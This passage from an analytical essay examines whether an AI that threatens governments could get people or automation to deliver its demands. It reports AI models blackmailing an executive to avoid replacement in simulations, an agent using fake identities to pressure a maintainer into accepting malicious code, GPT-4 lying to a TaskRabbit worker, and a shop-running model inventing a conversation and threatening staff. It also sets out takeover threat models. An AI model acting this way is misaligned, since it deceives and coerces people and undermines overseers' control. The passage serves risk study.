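It is hard to say which of these conditions an AI coercer would resemble. Unlike the computer in Sanfey's scanner experiment, it would demand computing power for its own use. Some people would suspect that its developer or a foreign government was behind the demands, and might then react as they would to a human extortionist. The stakes also differ, because a person who refuses in these games loses only some money, whereas an AI coercer might threaten her family.

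### Orders from robots

The official who connects the AI's servers would be following an instruction, so the situation is closer to an obedience experiment than to bargaining. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter tell volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know that. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment with 740 participants and found that 43.6% continued to the maximum of 450 volts. The rate varied with factors including the experimenter's legitimacy, his distance from the volunteer, and group pressure to disobey.

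In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (2023), Grzyb, Maj and Doliński had a humanoid robot give the orders to 20 people and a professor give them to another 20. Obedience was very high in both groups, and the researchers found no effect of who gave the orders. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when robot tells them*, such studies now stop at ten buttons and a supposed 150-volt shock for ethical reasons.

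That limit makes a difference hard to detect, because nearly everyone obeys a human up to that point. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), Grzyb and Dolinski found that 36 of 40 people in the standard role pressed all ten buttons for a human experimenter. The groups in the robot study were also small. If 18 of 20 people had obeyed the professor and only 13 of 20 the robot, the difference would still not have been statistically significant. The robot study shows that people will follow a robot's unpleasant orders in a university laboratory, but not that they obey robots as readily as they obey humans.

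People disobey more readily when the work is tedious. Cormier and colleagues (2013), at the University of Manitoba, asked 27 people to rename computer files by hand in increasingly large batches. Participants could leave whenever they liked, but when they tried to stop, either a man or a small humanoid robot urged them to continue. Twelve of the 14 people supervised by the man kept going for the full 80 minutes, compared with six of the 13 supervised by the robot. Some participants argued or tried to bargain with the robot, and many still did what it said.

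*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result from a visual search task. When participants asked to stop, a coach repeatedly urged them to keep practising. People complied with robot coaches for up to 11 minutes, but less than with a human coach, and making the robot more human-like had only weak effects. The pattern held in a second study, whose participants came from an organisation with a strict chain of command. SWPS University's *When robot becomes boss* describes related research by Maj and colleagues (2025), in which people doing tedious tasks obeyed a robot supervisor somewhat less than a human one and worked more slowly under the robot.

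An AI coercer might not be able to keep a large data centre running with technicians who obey about half the time, or who take three times as long over each job. Controlling rewards does not necessarily make people more compliant. In an experiment by Saunderson and Nejat (2021), a small robot was better at getting people to change their answers when it acted as a peer than when it acted as an authority that controlled their rewards and penalties.

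In all these experiments, a university had put the robot in charge. Participants had agreed to take part, and they could reasonably assume that the researchers approved of the robot's orders and wouldn't let anyone come to serious harm. Because the robot's legitimacy came from the university, the studies are fairly relevant to an official who receives the AI's demand as an instruction from her ministry, but much less relevant to one who receives it directly from the AI. A better test of the second case would have a robot give orders that the experimenters appeared not to want.

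The robots also said little. An experimenter secretly controlled the one in Manitoba and had it repeat a few encouragements. A current language model could answer each objection at length, which might raise compliance. People also have far more experience of taking advice from machines now than they did in 2013.

### Accepting an AI that the government appointed

Surveys about AI in government ask whether people would accept the AI's decisions as legitimate. *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* compared decisions by EU politicians, by an AI system alone, and by the two together, in an online experiment with 572 people. Respondents separately rated whether citizens had a say, whether the process was sound and whether the results were good. They rated politicians alone highest on giving citizens a say, but rated politicians working with AI about as highly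 on the process and the results. They tended to regard the AI as illegitimate when it decided alone.

Other research finds that people want a person involved. In three studies in the UK, Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen (2024) found that people preferred AI to support public decisions rather than make them, and accepted it more readily on questions that weren't ideologically charged. Officials' views matter more for implementation, since officials would do the work. In a survey experiment with 932 Finnish civil servants, human involvement and openness about the algorithm both made automated decisions seem considerably more legitimate.

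In *Ruled by robots* (2024), participants chose whether a person or an algorithm should decide how to redistribute money among them. More than 60% chose the algorithm, yet participants rated the decisions more favourably when a person had made them. Their ratings depended mainly on how much they received and whether the result fitted some principle of fairness.

In 2021 IE University in Spain reported that 51% of Europeans it surveyed would support giving some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm. The question was hypothetical and the poll predates ChatGPT, so part of that support may have been dissatisfaction with politicians. Answers also depend on what people have just been thinking about. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports a survey experiment on recruitment with more than 11,000 people in eight European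 countries. Respondents who first considered discrimination by AI became more critical of human recruiters, while those who first considered discrimination by humans worried less about AI.

None of these studies covered an AI that had taken its position by force. Citizens who approve of an algorithm selecting tax returns for audit are approving of a system that the finance ministry bought, that a court can review and that the next government can switch off. In Weber's terms, the algorithm has legal authority, which comes from the office that uses it. An AI that threatened the finance minister would have no such authority. If people already object to an AI deciding alone after an elected government has appointed it, they would presumably object more to one that had taken power by force.

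The surveys suggest how a coerced government might make a concession look acceptable. If ministers kept signing the decisions and described the AI as an adviser, the arrangement would resemble the mixture of human and machine that respondents accept most easily. Officials might go along with it for some time. But the resemblance would depend on keeping the threat secret, and would probably end when somebody leaked the threat.

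### Persuasion as a substitute for legitimacy

An AI that nobody appointed might still be able to talk people into helping it. The strongest evidence on this comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a set of four experiments involving 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with an AI or a person, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured persuasion against a chat about something unrelated to politics:

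| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | Additional points for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but none clearly beat the AI. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

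The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants mostly couldn't tell when a partner was making things up. An AI coercer could exploit this, for example by flooding an anxious official with reasons to think compliance was safe.

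In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. These donations are better evidence about concessions than a change of opinion, because participants gave up money. But the sum was tiny, and most people already consider the cause good.

The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. When the donors received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, neither the AI's earlier appeal nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on what they gave.

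Persuasion of this kind might get an official to approve a single payment. But to maintain a guarantee that people won't interfere with it, the AI would have to keep persuading the same people and anyone who replaced them. Repeated conversations might sustain or even strengthen the effect, but the experiments didn't test that. By contrast, an official who accepts her ministry's right to instruct her doesn't need to be persuaded each time.

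The participants had also volunteered for a paid study and agreed to talk. They didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI, and they had no reason to think it meant them harm. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive, but knowing that an AI wrote a message is very different from knowing that the writer has threatened to kill you. Some officials who knew about the threat would refuse to read the messages, and a government could cut the AI off from many others. The government could also use its own AI systems to argue the other side.

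## Whether AI systems can enlist people or do without them

A university backed the robots in those experiments, but an AI coercer would have to find its own helpers. It might need very few if machines already did most of the work it wanted done. Writers on AI risk disagree about how long an AI would need any human help, and there is now a little evidence on whether real AI systems can recruit people.

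### How long an AI would need people

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that a rogue AI would have to rely on humans to act in the physical world until robots are as dexterous and as common as people. In particular, it would depend on human industry for electricity and hardware. But they think that in a strongly hierarchical government or company, it could influence the leaders, who would influence everyone below them, so it wouldn't have to win over each worker. Vichy France's record supports this last claim for tax collection, but less so for conscripted labour.

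The 2026 essay *Extinction Attacks* argues that a superintelligent AI that killed everyone but left every computer intact would have to run power stations and electricity grids itself within hours or days. Within a few years it would also have to replace its worn-out chips, which takes mines, factories and shipping in many countries. Without enough robots or surviving workers, the AI would have gained only a few years of safety. A failed attack could be even worse for it. If a pathogen killed 100 million people and the survivors knew which AI had made it, they would probably try to wipe that AI from every server in the world.

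The essay doesn't estimate how fast the chips would fail, but figures Meta published in 2024 allow a rough guess. While training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 processors, Meta recorded roughly 200 failures of processors or their memory in 54 days, a rate of about 8% a year. If every failure were permanent and nobody replaced anything, more than three-quarters of the processors would still work after three years, and about two-thirds after five. Older chips may fail faster, and pumps and network equipment fail too. Still, an AI whose workers had died would probably lose its electricity long before it lost most of its chips.

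At the same rate, an AI with 10,000 processors would need about 15 replacements a week. A handful of technicians could install these from a stock of spares. Most of the people the AI depended on would therefore work elsewhere, for instance at the power station or the chip factory, and many would never know they were working for it.

This dependence makes the AI's threat less believable but its promise to hold back more believable. Bengio and colleagues compare the AI to a predator, which has to leave some of its prey alive. They expect any deal with a self-preserving AI to last only until the AI is strong enough to take over. Better robots would therefore make the AI's threats more believable and its promises less so, much as massing troops does for a state.

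*Extinction Attacks* suggests prolonging AI systems' dependence on people, for example by keeping human labour in the AI supply chain and keeping data centres connected to national grids instead of letting them generate their own power. Both measures would make a mass killing less attractive to an AI. They would also cost money, and competing companies may not want to pay.

### If refusal stops working

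Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think competition will push people out of government work. Like La Boétie, they hold that rulers depend on people who can refuse to serve them, and they think this is partly why states look after their citizens. AI systems could take over much of the work of officials and soldiers. A government that kept its human staff would fall behind its rivals, so governments would replace them even if no AI was plotting anything. Kulveit and colleagues see a mild version of the result in states that live on oil revenue and so can listen less to their citizens.

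*AI-enabled coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies similar reasoning to a leader who wants to seize power. If AI systems loyal to him alone could replace his soldiers, civil servants and workers, he could withstand a general strike.

The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho also expects capable AI and humanoid robots to break the mutual dependence on which democratic institutions rest. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) begins with an episode of an animated series in which a superintelligent yogurt demands a 100-year lease on Ohio and threatens to share its knowledge with China. The American government agrees. The yogurt later gives the government a plan for paying off the national debt and warns it to follow the plan exactly, but the government does not. Carvalho interprets the yogurt as the human elite that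 will control AI.

These arguments are about the future, and mainly about power held by governments, companies and elites. But they also apply to a government that has given in to an AI. A head of government with obedient software would have fewer civil servants to persuade. In the earlier example, three demands each had an 80% chance of success, so the chance of full delivery was 51%. If software could deliver the computing power with 99% reliability, that chance would rise to 63%.

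That assumes the software does what the government tells it. Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and that armed forces buy from several suppliers. An AI system trained this way might also refuse an unlawful order to ignore an attempted mass murder. Forethought also warns that somebody could give AI systems a hidden loyalty, and that an entire AI workforce could inherit it from a few compromised systems. If that loyalty was to the coercer, the government might be unable to carry out its decision to resist.

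An AI could also threaten a government that had replaced its staff by refusing to do the work they used to do. Carvalho writes that AI companies could one day launch the equivalent of a national strike by cutting off applications a country depends on. An AI that ran a pensions office could similarly refuse to pay pensions. It could end the refusal as soon as the government complied, more easily than it could stop an epidemic, and it could attach a separate penalty to each demand, as Pauly advises. The threat would work only if the ministry had no other way to pay pensions.

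### Blackmail and pressure by AI systems so far

In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described simulations in which AI systems resorted to blackmail. It gave 16 models from several companies the job of handling a fictional firm's email. From the messages, the model learned that an executive meant to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. In the version where the firm's plans also conflicted with the goal the researchers had given the model, the share of runs with blackmail varied greatly:

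| Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% (12% after a small change to the prompt) |

The researchers had deliberately closed off other options. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, and that the chief executive and the rest of the board were out of reach. The model didn't misbehave when it faced neither replacement nor a conflict over goals. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour outside tests, and all of these models are now old.

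The simulations can't show whether anyone would comply, because no real executive had to answer, but they do show whom the models targeted. The models demanded that an executive cancel a shutdown, which is a small guarantee of being left alone. He was the one person who could cancel it, and the harm they threatened would fall mainly on him. Software could carry out that threat by sending an email. But if the executive complied, he would have to explain the cancellation to a board that wanted the new system. The model would also still have his secret, so he could expect it to threaten him again.

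The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, describes a case from July 2026 in which an AI system needed a real person's cooperation. AISI was testing models on a hacking exercise when an *agent* (an AI system that works through a task on its own) running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. The agent needed approval from the project's maintainer, so it created false identities and used them to press for it, but the maintainer refused.

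AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them, which occurred in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, and errors in the instructions sometimes led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed by permitted means. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

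SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* describes how the pressure nearly worked. A student in Texas had warned the maintainer about the code. Two accounts then argued with him, and he began to doubt his conclusion, not knowing that the same AI was behind both. He ran the code in a protected environment, checked it with help from a Claude model, and found that he had been right. Many officials deciding whether to resist a concession could not test their conclusions this way. An AI that could invent colleagues who were all complying might exploit the pressure to conform that Kuran describes.

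The agent made no threat, though, and the maintainer risked nothing by refusing. The incident shows that an AI may try to recruit an implementer by deception even when nobody has asked it to, and that one careful person can stop it. The agents enlisted one another more easily. One posted public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

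Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the episode from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless found similar problems in models from other companies. A government negotiating with such a system would have little reason to trust what it said it would do next.

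Criminals have used AI for extortion. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one person had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, choose how much to demand from each and write the threatening notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Claude did work that might once have taken a team, but a human ran the operation and stood to receive the money. Anthropic did not say how many victims paid.

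### AI systems as employers

An AI might do better by offering to pay people. In a test that OpenAI described in 2023, its GPT-4 model, with some help from researchers, asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had poor eyesight, and he solved the puzzle. He didn't know who was employing him, and he had little reason to find out for such a small job.

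Since 1 February 2026, the website RentAHuman has let AI agents openly hire people for jobs in the physical world. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* reports that almost 600,000 people have registered, but registrations are a poor measure of how much work gets done. Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, writes that when the site claimed more than 70,000 workers, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. About 70 AI agents were using it. One agent offered $40 for collecting something from a post office, and 30 people applied, but nobody did the job. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter describes earning nothing.

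The company says on its page at Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, that it now handles real work, including data collection and an experiment with a laundromat managed by an AI. It doesn't say how many jobs people have completed. Early reports suggest that plenty of people were willing to work for an AI, but too few agents could organise the work and see it through. The workers know that an AI may be hiring them, but may not know who controls it.

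JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that contract and labour law don't fit an employer that isn't a legal person. A worker who isn't paid can't sue the AI and would have to look for a company or person behind it. That risk matters little for a $40 errand but would matter much more to an electrician whom an AI asked to leave her job and work for it for five years.

People will also take direction from a machine when a company backs it. Millions of drivers and couriers take jobs from apps that set their pay and can suspend them. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month. Staff from a partner firm, Andon Labs, stocked the shelves. The model lost money and made up a conversation with an Andon employee who didn't exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find someone else to do the restocking. The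 threat had no effect because the staff worked for Andon, not the model. Current models would probably run the shop better, but they would still lack authority over the staff.

A criminal case unrelated to rogue AI may be the best guide to whether an AI could find people to host its machines. In 2025, an American court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Koreans pose as American remote workers. She kept their employers' laptops in her home, where investigators seized more than 90. The scheme reached 309 companies and brought in over $17 million. So a distant employer with no legal standing can find someone to plug in its computers and keep them running. But the hundreds of specialised chips that a large AI model might need would be much harder to hide in a house.

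All of these people were doing ordinary-looking work for an employer that hadn't threatened them. Anyone who helped an AI after it had publicly threatened mass murder would risk prison and their neighbours' hatred. The AI would probably have to recruit workers before making its threat, or keep them from learning who they were working for.

### What governments have automated

Governments already use software for much of their routine administration. The US Treasury makes more than a billion payments a year, nearly all of them electronically. Before it pays, however, an official at the spending agency must certify the payment, and the law makes that official personally liable if it is improper. Even when software prepares the whole batch, the certifying official therefore has a strong reason to ask what the payments are for.

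An automated system can collect large sums when it acts in a government's name. From 2015 Australia's welfare agency used software to estimate people's past earnings and demand repayment of benefits, a scheme known as Robodebt. The method was unlawful, and it produced demands for more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people, who paid about A$750 million before the government abandoned the scheme and refunded them. Many people who owed nothing paid because they recognised the agency and because it could take money from their benefits or tax refunds. An AI working through such an agency would have the same advantages until a court intervened.

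Permits are mostly automated only in simple cases. Many American towns use software that instantly approves standard rooftop solar panels. German law allows a fully automated decision only where a statute provides for it and an official would have no discretion. A large data centre raises questions about noise, water and the electricity grid, so planners and politicians usually have to decide, and local residents can object.

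Some governments have automated signing while leaving the decision to a person. In 2011 President Obama was in France when Congress extended parts of the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, so he told his staff to sign the extension with a machine in Washington. Albania announced in 2025 that an AI system called Diella would be its minister for public procurement, but the decree made the prime minister responsible for the system.

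This kind of automation removes many of the people who might delay an order but keeps the few who can give one. Each remaining official therefore has a higher *q*, which in the earlier example is the chance that her refusal decides the outcome. This helps a coercer because it could concentrate its threats on fewer people, but each of them could also block the concession alone.

### What robots can do

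Factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots at the end of 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. That is fewer than one for every 700 workers, and most repeat a single task in a place built for it. Humanoid robots are starting to do simple factory work. The American company Figure said in late 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant during an 11-month trial. Another company, 1X, began taking orders for a household robot in October 2025 and planned to have human operators guide it remotely through chores it hadn't learned.

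Robots are improving quickly, so these examples may soon be out of date. An AI also wouldn't need robots to be as common as people, only to have enough for its own purposes. Replacing 15 processors a week in a building designed for robots seems fairly easy. Repairing a damaged transformer in a storm is much harder, and manufacturing a new one takes a factory with its own suppliers.

### Which steps still need a person

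For the three demands in the made-up case, the division of labour at the end of 2026 looks roughly like this:

| Concession | Steps software could do | Steps that need people | What would change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Send digital money, assign machines, open the network, diagnose faults | Authorising the deal, holding the property, repairing equipment, supplying power and parts | Capable repair robots, large stocks of spares, laws that let an AI own property |
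| Repeal of a law | Draft the bill, change the forms, switch off automated checks | Voting, signing, judging legal challenges | Legislatures or courts that delegate decisions to AI |
| Promise not to shut the AI down | Hold back automated weapons and security systems, watch for some violations | Everyone else who could attack it or cut its power | Automated armed forces and power plants, an AI with its own electricity and many hidden copies |

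Computing power is the easiest of these to obtain with few people, since an engineer who assigns machines mostly types commands that an AI could type itself. Banks and exchanges abroad could still block the money. The longer an AI wanted to keep the machines, the more it would depend on people, because somebody has to deliver parts. It might need hardly any deliveries in three months, but to keep the machines for ten years it would have to secure a steady supply.

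Software could write a repeal bill in minutes, but legislators would still have to vote for it, and an AI has no obvious way to do that for them. It could try to persuade them, but the effects of a single conversation fade within months. Once the bill had passed, automation would make it quicker to implement. If a cloud company uses software to check its customers, one engineer can turn the check off everywhere, without waiting for hundreds of inspectors to change their habits. A later government could undo the concession just as fast, because the engineer could turn the check back on in an afternoon.

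Automation helps least with the hands-off guarantee because the guarantee depends on people not acting, including anyone with a grudge and access to the building. Software can only replace people who would otherwise have to act. Removing the staff from a data centre and its power plant would leave fewer people with access, but AI systems that can hack would let more people attack from outside.

An AI that understood its dependence on human workers might ask for robots. Bengio and colleagues expect a rogue AI to use its influence over governments to get more data centres, looser regulation and faster progress in robotics. A robot factory would look like any other transfer of resources, and it might be popular because it would bring jobs and investment. But it would also reduce the AI's need for the electricians and suppliers who could still stop it by refusing to cooperate.
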